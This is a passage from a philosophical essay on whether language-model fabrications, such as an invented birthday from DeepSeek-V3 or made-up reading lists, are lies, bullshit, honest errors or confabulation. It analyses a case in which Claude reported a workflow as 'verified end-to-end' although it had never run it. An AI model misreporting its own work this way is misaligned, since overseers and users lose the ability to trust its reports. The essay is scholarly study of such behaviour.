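| Holguín | Knows it is false | Probably not a lie | Not a lie |

At a credence of 0.6, the model treats 15 June as probably right. If the other 40% is spread evenly, each remaining date gets about 0.1%, so 15 June is by far its best guess. Giving that date is therefore not a lie on Carson's main wording or Marsili's account, although it still presents a guess as a fact. It might be a lie on Sorensen's definition or Carson's alternative wording, because someone who is only 60% sure of something arguably doesn't believe it.

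Krauss's condition gives different results for different users. If a user had no idea of the date and now trusts the model, their expected score would rise from about 40 cents to 60 cents, because the model's date has a 60% chance of being right. If the user already gave 15 June a credence of 0.5, their expected score would fall from 75 cents to 60. The model could expect either result only if it had some idea of what the user already thought.

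Low confidence doesn't necessarily make a false statement less harmful. *Lying and Uncertainty* describes research suggesting that people who tell "partial lies", which contradict something they only partly believe, can damage others' knowledge more than outright liars because they are harder to spot. Models that fabricate may pose a similar problem, since a model that invents one reference in five is probably harder to catch than one that invents them all.

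### The date and the claim to know it

The discussion so far has covered only whether the date was a lie. The answer also implied that the model knew the date, since the prompt was to give the date only if the model knew it.

Knowing something requires more than finding it likely, and on the usual view it requires believing it outright. So a model that was 60% sure the date was 15 June, and could tell that it was only 60% sure, would think that it didn't know the date. Raising the model's credence from 1/365 to 0.6 changes several verdicts on the date, but the model would still think that its implied claim to know the date was false.

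The prompt made this implication unusually clear, but it may be present whenever someone asserts something. Timothy Williamson proposed that a rule governs assertion, which Benton, in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, words as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p." If Williamson is right, people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, just as people who give orders represent themselves as having the authority to give them. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "Kalai was born on 15 June, but I don't know that he was." It would also mean that a model that lists five articles without hedging implies that it knows they exist, even though the user never asked it to list only articles it knew of.

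Some philosophers prefer a weaker rule that requires speakers only to believe what they assert or have adequate evidence for it. On that view, a model that was 60% sure might imply only that it had some reason to think the articles existed, which could be true. This dispute matters less for the birthday because the prompt was a request for knowledge.

It is unclear whether a false implied claim is a lie. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's partner John asks her whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. On the traditional definition, she misled John without lying to him. Jörg Meibauer thinks that such implications can be lies. Benton thinks they can't, partly because people can deny what they only implied, as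 Mary can by pointing out that she never said she hadn't seen Valentino.

It is harder to deny that DeepSeek-V3 claimed to know the birthday. People can state something by giving a response whose meaning they have agreed on. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror, Eric Meza, stayed silent and did not raise his hand when the court questioned the group. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. The prompt set up a similar signal by telling the model to give a date if it knew one. On this reading, the model stated that it knew the date by answering "15-06". But people often add "if you know" to a question out of politeness, and a model might treat the phrase as padding.

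Implied claims may also count as lies without such a signal. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Lying with Uninformative Speech Acts*, notes a growing case that people can lie by presupposing something false, without asserting it. If so, a model that gives its best guess at a date could still be lying by implying that it knows the date.

For the claim to be a lie in any of these ways, the model must have had some view about its own ignorance, but it may have had none, or more than one. Pepp describes a similar problem in people. A British professor's hiring decisions show that deep down she believes British degrees are superior, but when she considers the evidence, she judges that foreign degrees are just as good. To ward off funding cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, although in a sense she believes what she said. This suggests that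 whether speakers are lying depends on what they would judge if they considered the question. A model that wrote "I don't know this date" in its reasoning and then answered "15-06" would resemble the professor in this respect. DeepSeek-V3 gave only dates, so we have no comparable evidence of what it judged.

By hedging, a model can avoid claiming to know something. "Probably 15 June" accurately reports the model's confidence if it is 60% sure, but greatly overstates it if its credence is 1 in 365. A 2022 reply to Holguín by Noah Betz-Richman argues that hedged statements can be lies too, so a model that says "probably" has not necessarily avoided lying.

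When Claude reported that its workflow was "verified end-to-end", it stated outright that it had checked its work. Whether that was a lie therefore depends on what Claude believed about the checks it had run, not on whether a false implication can be a lie. If Claude knew that it had never executed the workflow, the report meets even Holguín's condition for lying.

### The case for requiring knowledge

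John Turri supports Holguín's view by comparing lying to cheating. People cheat when they knowingly break a rule. If the rule is to assert only what you know, he argues, a liar is someone who asserts what they know is false. In Benton's version of this account, the speaker must also intend to represent themselves as knowing, or at least believing, what they say.

Benton's version handles long lists well. Suppose a model names five articles and gives each an 80% chance of existing, independently of the others. The chance that all five exist is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the model says they all exist, it asserts something it thinks is probably false, which meets Marsili's condition for lying, even though it thinks each article probably exists. Benton gives the similar example of an author who believes every claim in her long book but expects that at least one is wrong. If she asserted all the claims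 together, she would be asserting something she believes is false, but it would be strange to call her a liar. On Benton's account she isn't one, because she doesn't know that any of the claims is false.

Some AI researchers make a similar distinction for practical reasons. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as knowingly generating falsehoods to achieve some further objective, and hallucination as unintentional falsehood. This separates a model that has the right answer but gives another from one that has no answer to give, and the two need different remedies.

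Their way of measuring lies fits the philosophers' definitions less well. They count a false answer as a lie if the prompt gave the model a reason to lie, and some of their prompts simply tell it to lie, for example about the capital of Australia. A user who has asked for a lie won't be deceived by it, and the model isn't guaranteeing them anything. They treat ordinary wrong answers to simple factual questions as hallucinations, so DeepSeek-V3's dates would count as hallucinations whether or not the model believed them.

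### Statements that the speaker knows are groundless

The main problem with requiring knowledge is that it seems to excuse people who confidently say things they know they have no basis for. The cook with the curry doesn't know that there is nutmeg in it, so by Holguín's standard he hasn't lied to his guest. By the same standard, a model that knew Kalai was born in autumn would be lying if it answered "15-06", but a model that knew nothing about him would not, even though both could have answered "I don't know".

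Holguín replies that the second model would be bullshitting. He counts people as bullshitting when they know that they don't know whether what they say is true, and he treats bullshit and lies as mutually exclusive. Benton calls it a "vicious assertion" when someone asserts something they believe they don't know, and he counts lies as a special case of this. Neither philosopher thinks that such a speaker has done nothing wrong. Their views largely answer the objection, but also imply that a model can be dishonest without lying in their sense.

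Turri's comparison with cheating may not support the requirement. Marsili points out that you can knowingly break Williamson's rule by asserting something you know you don't know, even if you don't know that it is false. If we define lying as cheating at assertion, then a model that recognised its own ignorance and answered "15-06" anyway was lying. Marsili doesn't adopt this definition. Its drawback is that somebody who sincerely believes something, but knows that the belief is only a hunch, would be lying whenever they asserted it without a hedge.

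Marsili also argues that whether someone has lied shouldn't depend on facts they are unaware of. In his example, Pinocchio owes a friend 15 liras and says that he doesn't have 15 on him, although he has put 20 in a hidden pocket. His twin does the same, but some of the twin's money has fallen through a hole in the pocket without his noticing. The twin therefore doesn't know that his statement is false, and if he has lost more than 5 liras, it is true. Marsili finds it implausible that only Pinocchio lied.

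### Whether people say that a robot can lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested a similar case on ordinary people, and whether they would apply the word "lie" to a machine. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He kept 333 after excluding those who failed a check, answered in under ten seconds or were not native English speakers.

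Each participant read one version of a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel, and answered questions about it, including whether Ken had lied. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others he is "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." In half of the versions she is in her office. In the other half she has gone out on an errand without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true.

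When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In every version, about three quarters or more said that Ken had intended to deceive the guest, although when the statement was true, more said so about the human than about the robot. Participants blamed the human and the robot about equally.

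The answers about the accidentally true statement count against Holguín's view, at least as an account of what people ordinarily mean by lying. Ken couldn't have known that his statement was false, because it was true, but most participants still said that he had lied. However, Benton cites a 2015 study by Angelo and John Turri in which most people required a lie to be false. According to Marsili, later research traced that result to how the researchers had asked the question, and the Turris weakened their claim to say only that typical lies are false.

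Participants may have been speaking loosely when they said that a robot had lied. Kneer cites earlier research in which participants could say that an AI system had "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of knowledge proper, but most chose not to.

But Kneer's story told participants that the robot "knows" and "thinks" things and can make its own decisions. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a machine once they accept that it has beliefs, not whether they would think a chatbot has any. Ken also had a belief about where the manager was, whereas DeepSeek-V3 probably had none about Kalai's birthday. An experimenter could test what people would call a fabricated date by changing the story so that Ken has no idea where the manager is but still tells the guest that she is out.

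## Fabrication as bullshit

A receptionist who tells a guest that the manager is out, but has no idea where she is, is more like Ben than Anna. Holguín would say that the receptionist is bullshitting because he knows that he doesn't know. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986, published as a book in 2005) instead describes a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Such a person may not even have noticed that he doesn't know.

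### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt imagines a Fourth of July orator who speaks at length about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders received. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot, and he doesn't really care what they believe about the founders. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to give them beliefs about history that he thinks are false.

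Another example comes from Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected because her description was much more specific than anything she knew, and she wasn't trying to get it right.

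DeepSeek-V3's answer, "15-06", is too specific in the same way. If the model had no information about Kalai's birthday, it could truthfully have said only that he was born on some day of the year.

Frankfurt thinks lying takes more discipline than bullshitting. A liar has to think he knows what is true and design his falsehood to fit the truths around it, whereas a bullshitter can make up the context too. This is a good description of an invented reading list, in which the model makes up the authors, journals and years along with the titles.

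Frankfurt also thinks that people can't avoid bullshitting when they have to talk about things they know little about. His examples are public figures, and citizens who feel they should have an opinion on everything. A chatbot that takes questions on every subject is in a similar position, unless it can say "I don't know".

Frankfurt describes the essence of bullshit in two ways that don't quite agree. When he discusses Fania Pascal, he says it is "indifference to how things really are". When he compares bullshitters with liars, he says the one thing a bullshitter must do is misrepresent "what he is up to", by hiding that he doesn't care whether his words are true. Pascal may have been indifferent, but she was probably trying to be colourful, not hiding anything.

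Frankfurt's discussion of bull sessions suggests that bullshit requires more than indifference to the truth. In a bull session, friends try out opinions about religion, politics or sex without committing to them. They aren't much constrained by the truth, but Frankfurt says this differs from bullshit because they don't pretend to be.

### Cohen's unclarifiable text

Cohen replied to Frankfurt in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), arguing that Frankfurt had described only one kind of bullshit. Cohen was interested in academic writing, where he thought the fault often lay in the text rather than in the author's state of mind. A reader can believe a piece of bullshit and repeat it in good faith. Cohen was most concerned with text that nobody can make clear, because any clear version is no longer recognisable as a version of the original. One sign of such text is that adding or removing the word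 "not" doesn't change how plausible it is.

According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), Frankfurt replied that Cohen never says what "clear" means. Most fabrications would be clear even under an exact definition. "Kalai was born on 15 June" is easy to understand, and adding "not" greatly changes its plausibility. For someone with no evidence, the original has a 1 in 365 chance of being true and its negation 364 in 365. An invented reading list is also clear, which is partly why people go looking for the articles.

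Cohen mentions other faults that can make a text bullshit, including speculation that nobody could check and arguments that are grossly insensitive to evidence. These are closer to fabrication, although anyone can check a fabricated reading list in a library. His suggestion that we judge the product instead of the producer has been more influential in the debate about language models.

### The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit

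Wyatt, in *Output first*, traces this debate to "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. Hicks and colleagues respond to the tension in Frankfurt's account by counting any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They then distinguish hard from soft bullshit, and count Pascal's remark and many advertisements as soft because the speakers aren't trying to mislead anyone about their aims. A cigarette company, for example, hides little because few people expect it to believe that smokers are as brave as cowboys.

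Their argument that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter runs roughly as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. If it has intentions, they reflect what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. It still doesn't intend to convey truths.
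5. Something that doesn't intend to convey truths is indifferent to the truth.
6. ChatGPT's output is therefore bullshit, whether or not it has intentions.

The fifth step doesn't follow unless the argument also rules out an intention to hide the truth. When Anna tells the reporter that Kalai was born on 3 July, she doesn't intend to convey a truth, but she isn't indifferent to the truth either, because she is trying to hide it. Hicks and colleagues do say that ChatGPT can't care about conveying or hiding the truth, since it can't care about anything. That is enough if the model has no intentions. If it does have intentions, they need to show that sounding human is the only relevant one. A model that wrote "verified end-to-end" to stop an employee from asking for more checks would be trying to hide the truth, so it wouldn't be indifferent to it.

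### If the model has no intentions

A rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, and Hicks and colleagues agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. But they argue that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts. They also distinguish ChatGPT from a book, which can contain bullshit but doesn't produce any.

The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) doubts that this is enough. If indifference is an attitude, then something without a mind can't be indifferent. Even if indifference is only the absence of concern, bullshitters have to say something, and on standard views saying something requires intentions. Pebbles that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone. Hicks and colleagues could appeal to Mallory's fictionalism, which they mention, and say that we can treat the output as meaningful even if it strictly isn't. But then the output might be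 bullshit only within the make-believe.

Suppose we set this problem aside and allow that anything that produces meaningful sentences can be a bullshitter. A talking thermometer that says "It is twenty degrees" produces a meaningful sentence and seems to be telling us something. But it has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths. By the argument above, it would be a soft bullshitter even if it were always right.

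Hicks and colleagues could reply that the thermometer's makers built it to be accurate, whereas ChatGPT's makers built it to be convincing. They do say that ChatGPT's design, unlike that of pens and dictionaries, makes it good at bullshit. But then the model's lack of intentions doesn't settle the matter, because we need to know what its makers built it to do whether or not it has intentions.

### What the model is built to do

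Hicks and colleagues describe a language model as a system for finding a likely continuation of a text. They accept that true sentences are often more likely than false ones, so the model may be right more often than chance. But they don't think this shows any concern for truth, since human bullshitters also mix in truths to be convincing. They make a similar argument about connecting a model to a database, saying that the model uses the information to make its answers more convincing, not to pass it on.

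Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to the claim that models only predict words also applies here. A system can come to track the truth because doing so helps with something else. Prediction is also only the first stage of training, and post-training can reward correct answers directly. Wyatt reports that the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) make this objection. They agree that models sometimes produce bullshit, but point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading.

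In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, the political theorist Andrew Routledge (2025) makes a similar point by comparing a language model to a compass, which helps us find north by following the Earth's magnetic field. A model that completes "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" with the most likely word also completes a true sentence. It tracks the truth indirectly, and how well it does so depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

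We can test whether a model tracks the truth by changing the facts it has access to. If a database gives Kalai's birthday as 4 October and the model answers "04-10", we can change the entry to 9 November and ask again. If the answer changes to match, it depends on the entry, much as what Carla said depended on what she believed. The test doesn't completely refute Hicks and colleagues, because the database's answer may also be the most convincing one to give. To separate the two explanations, we would need cases where the user would find a false answer more convincing than the true one.

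The compass analogy works better for Einstein's birthday than for Kalai's. Many texts give Einstein's birthday, so the model has something to follow. If no text gives Kalai's, the model is like a compass outside any magnetic field, whose needle still points somewhere. Routledge's reply therefore counts against calling everything a model says bullshit, but it is a much weaker defence of the answer "15-06".

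### The case for hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues also argue, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter. They think it may intend to deceive its users about what kind of thing they are talking to, rather than about the facts. They give two main reasons for attributing this intention to it.

One argument for attributing an intention to ChatGPT is that its function is to imitate human speech. Its makers developed it through a process much like artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind explain intentions in terms of functions and selection. On such a view, ChatGPT's function might amount to an intention to pass as a normal participant in a conversation.

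The other reason comes from Dennett's intentional stance. Hicks and colleagues claim that we make bad predictions if we treat ChatGPT as wanting to convey the truth, and that we can better predict when it will say something false by treating it as wanting to seem like a person.

The argument from function may prove too much. The function of a stick insect's shape is to deceive predators, but the insect doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Similarly, a model that developed to sound human may have no intention to deceive.

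It is also unclear whether imitation is ChatGPT's function. Routledge (2025) distinguishes several philosophical accounts of function in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, a rebuttal published, like the original paper, in *Ethics and Information Technology*. On Larry Wright's account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. People presumably keep using ChatGPT partly because it often gives them correct answers and working code. If so, giving correct answers may be as much a part of its function as sounding human.

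The argument from the intentional stance depends on which description of a model better predicts its behavior, and this may vary with the model and the question. Someone who assumes that a model wants to get a program working will often predict what it does next. When someone asks for a fact such as Kalai's birthday, the assumption that the model wants to give a plausible answer may be more accurate.

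Hicks and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT is trying to make readers think that a being with intentions and beliefs wrote the text. But if ChatGPT is trying to do that, it does have an intention, so the reader is partly right. Hicks and colleagues could reply that ChatGPT only pretends to have the kind of intentions people have, and they do say that it intends to deceive in a sense that is perhaps not literal. They could also say that ChatGPT pretends to be informing people when it is not. That would be closer to Frankfurt's account, but it again assumes that informing people isn't one of ChatGPT's aims.

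Hicks and colleagues think that if the model has no intentions, someone else may supply them. A student who submits an essay written by ChatGPT may not care whether it is true but wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it. This makes the student a bullshitter and ChatGPT a "bullshit machine". But someone who wants to know Kalai's birthday and asks the model for it isn't bullshitting, so in that case only the company could supply the intention.

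### Whether bullshit needs a motive

Tigard (2025) argues in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* that critics have been too quick to say language models are bullshitting. The output may resemble bullshit, but models lack the aims that Frankfurt attributes to a bullshitter. The orator, for example, wants to look patriotic, and Ben wants to get off the phone.

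Routledge also thinks that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. Somebody rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true, but isn't bullshitting. Routledge argues that the concept doesn't make sense without a motive that threatens respect for the truth.

Hicks and colleagues could answer that actors and singers don't present their words as fact, whereas a chatbot's answers look like statements of fact. This would explain, without appealing to motives, why the actor isn't a bullshitter. It would also fit Frankfurt's treatment of bull sessions, where everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. But the reply relies on how the output looks, while their definition of bullshit mentions only indifference to truth.

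Another possible answer is that training supplies something like a motive. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a customer when a package should arrive, without access to any shipping data. DeVilling blames RLHF, because people who compare two answers tend to prefer the polished, complete one and mark down one that admits ignorance. The model therefore learns to give answers that make a good impression. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index" and also finds that RLHF is associated with more indifference.

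DeVilling defines bullshit as communication in which the rewards for impressing an audience, rather than the evidence, determine how strongly something is asserted. Nobody needs to intend this, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". Despite the paper's title, DeVilling doesn't think the model is lying.

This account explains why a system without a mind might bullshit when a rock can't. It also explains the birthday answers fairly well, if DeepSeek-V3's training favoured giving a date over admitting ignorance. But DeVilling goes too far in saying that truth plays no part in the reward. Raters can mark down errors they notice, and they would probably notice a wrong date for Christmas, but probably not one for Kalai's birthday unless they looked it up. If so, training encourages indifference to truth mainly where mistakes are hard to spot.

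A model rewarded for pleasing people might still learn to track the truth, if telling the truth is a reliable way to please them. So we can't tell whether a model is indifferent to the truth just from a description of its reward.

### Bullshitting without a mind

Fisher avoids the question of motives by defining a form of bullshit for machines, in which a model responds to a request for facts with a statement that it hasn't assessed for truth. The definition doesn't require the model to say anything in the full sense, or to have any attitude to the truth. Responses to requests for fiction don't count, because the user doesn't want facts.

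Fisher thinks that models bullshit whenever they freely generate an answer to a factual question, but that they can stop. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 at which Major stepped too close to the edge, fell in and came out smiling in front of photographers. When Fisher repeated the prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that it knew of no such incident. Fisher suspected that it had begun to check its answers, but two replies can't rule out chance or some other change to the model.

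A model can avoid bullshitting in this sense by checking a draft answer against other sources, or by retrieving the answer from a source instead of generating it. This is so even if the source is bad and the answer is false. A model that searches the web and repeats the brain myth from a bad website isn't bullshitting, just as people who repeat what they read in a bad newspaper aren't.

Fisher's definition has less clear implications for a model that answers from memory. If someone asks us for the capital of France, we say "Paris" without looking it up, and nobody accuses us of bullshitting. Fisher holds that predicting the next word involves no assessment of truth. But in the Llama experiments that Williams and Bayne cite, the models seemed to use an internal representation of which statements are true. If a model uses such a representation when it answers, it has arguably assessed whether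 its answer is true. We would then have to look inside the model to find out whether it was bullshitting.

Claude's report about the workflow raises a different problem, because Claude did run some checks on the workflow. But the claim "verified end-to-end" was about the checks themselves. If Claude never compared that claim with the record of what it had run, it was bullshitting by Fisher's definition. Otherwise, it was careless or lying rather than bullshitting.

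### Whether true answers are bullshit too

If ChatGPT is always indifferent to the truth, its true statements are bullshit as well as its false ones. Hicks and colleagues accept this implication, which fits Frankfurt's view that bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made.

Hicks and colleagues need to limit their claim that chatbot output is bullshit to output that looks like a statement of fact. DeVilling reports that a model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit" doesn't apply to apologies, because we don't expect them to track the truth as assertions do. Wyatt makes a similar point about questions. Because questions aren't true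 or false, people who ask them are indifferent to their truth, but this doesn't make the questions bullshit.

A bigger problem is that their claim doesn't separate fabrications from well-founded answers. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, describes a useful difference between lies and bullshit. Suppose a friend who you know always exaggerates his insomnia tells you he slept three hours last night. You can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and just picked a low number, you can't infer anything from it.

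Landes thinks language models are bullshitting even when they name the capital of Canada correctly. But by this test, their answers differ. If a model gives "14-03" for Einstein's birthday 99% of the time because so many texts give that date, its answer is good evidence of when Einstein was born, whereas if it picks Kalai's birthday almost at random, its answer is no evidence. Calling both answers bullshit hides the difference that matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on them.

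Hicks and colleagues could reply that the label is a warning about the source. We may be right to distrust a witness who doesn't care about the truth, even when what he says is true. This reply is reasonable if we can't tell good answers from bad ones. It is less persuasive for a model that answers consistently when it has a basis for its answer and inconsistently when it doesn't, since we can find out which answers to distrust by asking several times.

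### Judging the output instead

Wyatt says that Gunkel and Coghlan want to identify bullshit by the faults in a model's output, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic, shallowness and false profundity. Their reasons are that this approach explains how a model trained to be correct can still produce bullshit, avoids comparing the model to a person who could care about the truth but doesn't, and counts only some of a model's output as bullshit.

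Wyatt illustrates the third reason with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of those it lists exists. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft paper as a tough referee would, and the report describes serious flaws in his arguments that he had missed. It would be natural to call only the list bullshit, but on Hicks and colleagues' account the report is bullshit too.

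None of the three reasons shows that we have to judge the output. Wyatt concedes that a better account of the process might answer the first and the third. On the second, he allows that it may eventually be desirable to treat more advanced models much more like people. Fisher's account, which looks at the process, arguably has all three advantages already. It is selective, it doesn't require the model to have attitudes, and it can count a model trained to be correct as bullshitting when the model doesn't check an answer.

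Wyatt develops a more exact definition from the work of the philosopher Florian Cova. For Cova, a statement is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked into it would find it much less interesting. In one example based on Cova's, a diner in Nice who speaks little French asks about a dish, and the waiter tells him that it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The dish turns out to be sardines in oil. An experienced diner could guess what the name means, but it makes the dish sound much more interesting than it is.

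In Wyatt's simpler version, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The waiter's answer doesn't help the diner choose a meal, and the invented articles don't help Wyatt find real ones. Claude's report, however, does help him improve his paper.

Wyatt also defines bullshitting without mentioning attitudes. A model is bullshitting if it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. DeepSeek-V3 meets this condition if it spreads its answers evenly over the 365 dates, because it will be wrong about 99.7% of the time. A model that names the right target for sotorasib nineteen times in twenty doesn't meet it, so when it names the wrong one, its answer is bullshit but the model isn't bullshitting.

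Whether a model tends to produce bullshit can also depend on the subject and the training. In another of Wyatt's examples, a user asks when Sally Hemings was born. A model trained only on recent medical articles that always answers will tend to produce bullshit, while one that has learned a lot about early American history and answers only when it has the information will not.

The table applies three of these accounts to the same answers, assuming Fisher is right that predicting the next word doesn't count as assessing an answer.

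| Answer | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15-06" for Kalai's birthday | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| The brain myth, from memory | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| The brain myth, from a bad website the model looked up | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
| "14-03" for Einstein's birthday, from memory | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Useful comments on a draft | Bullshit | Depends on whether the model assessed them | Not bullshit |

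Wyatt's account fits how people ordinarily complain about chatbots, and users can often apply it without knowing how a model works. Cohen gave similar reasons for criticising academic texts and not their authors. We can see the text but not what the author was thinking, and we might accuse an honest person unfairly. The first reason is weaker for language models, because researchers can examine what happens inside them.

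The account also treats a lucky guess differently from an unlucky one. If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to guess Kalai's real birthday, its answer would still have been a fabrication, but probably not bullshit, because it would have helped the user. Wyatt lists a lack of evidence among the features that make a statement more likely to be bullshit, but that feature isn't decisive.

The account's main drawback is that it doesn't distinguish bullshit from lies or honest errors. Anna, Ben and Carla all told the reporter that Kalai was born on 3 July, and none of them helped him find the real date. By Wyatt's definition, all three answers are bullshit, although Anna was lying and Carla believed what she said. Claude's "verified end-to-end" is bullshit too, since it didn't help the employee find out whether the workflow worked. Wyatt treats the cause of such an answer as a separate question. It might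 be a gap in the training data, the design of the model or a flaw in the prompt.

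## Fabrication as honest error, confabulation or negligence

Carla gave the reporter the wrong date, but she believed it and was as sure of it as she sounded. An honest error has to meet both conditions. If she had thought the date was probably 3 July but stated it flatly, she would have met only the first. Neither condition requires good reasons for the belief, so an honest error can still be careless.

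### The conditions applied to the four cases

The brain myth is the most likely to meet both conditions. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a paper on why models hallucinate, cites research suggesting that the myth appears more often than the correct claim in large collections of text. A model trained on such text might hold the myth as firmly as it holds many truths, and express no more confidence in it than it has. But some of the same texts call the claim a myth, so a model might be less sure of it. If the model gave the claim a credence of 0.7 but stated it without qualification, it would fail the second condition.

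The birthday answer fails the first condition if the model's credence in "15-06" was 1/365, which is far too low for belief. It fails the second if the model represents its own uncertainty, as some experiments suggest models do, because the answer expressed no doubt. If the model does not represent its uncertainty, it had no confidence to overstate, but it probably had no belief about the date either. In that case its answer, like a misprint, was not an honest error.

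Repeating the question helps distinguish the two cases only if the model's output is partly random. Developers can turn the randomness off, so the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 would then have given the same date every time, as Carla would, but it would have had no better basis for that date.

Some details in an invented reading list may meet the conditions while others don't. When ChatGPT described Kalai's dissertation, it may have been fairly confident about the university and had almost no basis for the title, but it stated both without qualification.

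Claude's claim of "verified end-to-end" could be an honest error if Claude took the phrase to mean something weaker than running the whole workflow, or if it wrongly believed that it had run the workflow. The second explanation is harder to accept because the session record showed that it hadn't, but people also misremember what they did an hour ago and report it without checking.

### "Hallucination"

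Calling these errors "hallucinations" makes them sound blameless, because people who hallucinate aren't lying about what they see and usually can't help seeing it. But Pantsar and Fabry point out that hallucinations are perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. They add that producing a sentence is a kind of action. Even if a model could perceive things, "hallucination" would describe its perception rather than the sentences it produces.

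Hilarius Bookbinder makes a similar point in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, using the psychologist William James's distinction between hallucinations and delusions. A delusion is a false opinion about a matter of fact and need not involve the senses, so Bookbinder thinks it is closer to what models have. One reader replied that models don't have opinions either.

"Hallucination" also suggests that a normally reliable process has broken down, but a model produces Einstein's birthday and Kalai's in the same way. *Language Without Propositions* objects that the word makes a basic design flaw look like a marginal bug. This is a good reason not to think of fabrication as a malfunction. The model's probabilities may still differ between the two answers, concentrated on one date for Einstein and spread over many for Kalai.

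OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that the term "hallucination" may encourage people to think of models as human, but kept using it. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, because companies may not want to say plainly that their products make mistakes. They offer no direct evidence for this, and "hallucination" is itself an unflattering word for a product's behaviour.

### "Confabulation"

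Confabulation has a better claim to fit, because it concerns what people say. Patients with Korsakov's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that usually results from alcoholism, fill the gaps with false stories that they believe. Bookbinder retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of one such patient, William Thompson. Within moments, Thompson took Sacks for a customer at his deli counter, an old friend, a kosher butcher and a car mechanic. (The details may not be reliable. The journalist Rachel Aviv reported in 2025 that Sacks had privately called parts of his books "pure fabrications".)

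Bookbinder compares this to an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot. He asked Grok the meaning of "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase he had just made up. Grok suggested a meaning and mentioned a Reddit post and a fiction site that supposedly used the phrase, but he could find neither. He thinks such answers are too orderly to be bullshit, and that the model is connecting scattered facts to fill a gap. However, Frankfurt never said bullshit had to be random, and an orderly answer can still come from someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

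Thompson gave several incompatible answers in a row and apparently believed each one as he gave it, so DeepSeek-V3's three dates for the birthday don't prove that it disbelieved any of them. The dates would count as clinical confabulation, though, only if the model treated each one as true when it wrote it and nothing in the model registered that the date was a guess. Clinical confabulation is therefore a kind of honest error in which the belief has an unusually poor basis.

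People who recommend the word "confabulation" for chatbots often leave out the requirement of belief. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, describes a brain that fills a gap in memory convincingly and without intending to deceive. A student who guesses a date in an exam roughly fits that description, but he knows he is guessing. The definition by the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and the psychologist Rochelle Cox requires the speaker to genuinely believe the story, which may be inaccurate or just badly supported. It could therefore cover a fabricated date that happened to be right, but only if the model believed it.

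Some confabulation is about the speaker's own past, so a model's false claim to have run code resembles it more closely than an invented birthday does. Pantsar and Fabry argue that chatbots can't confabulate in this sense because they have no personal experiences to misremember. The argument is weaker for a system like Claude, which had run some checks on the workflow and then misreported them. But unlike Thompson, who couldn't recover his lost memories, Claude could have consulted the session record.

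### Whether the words work as metaphors

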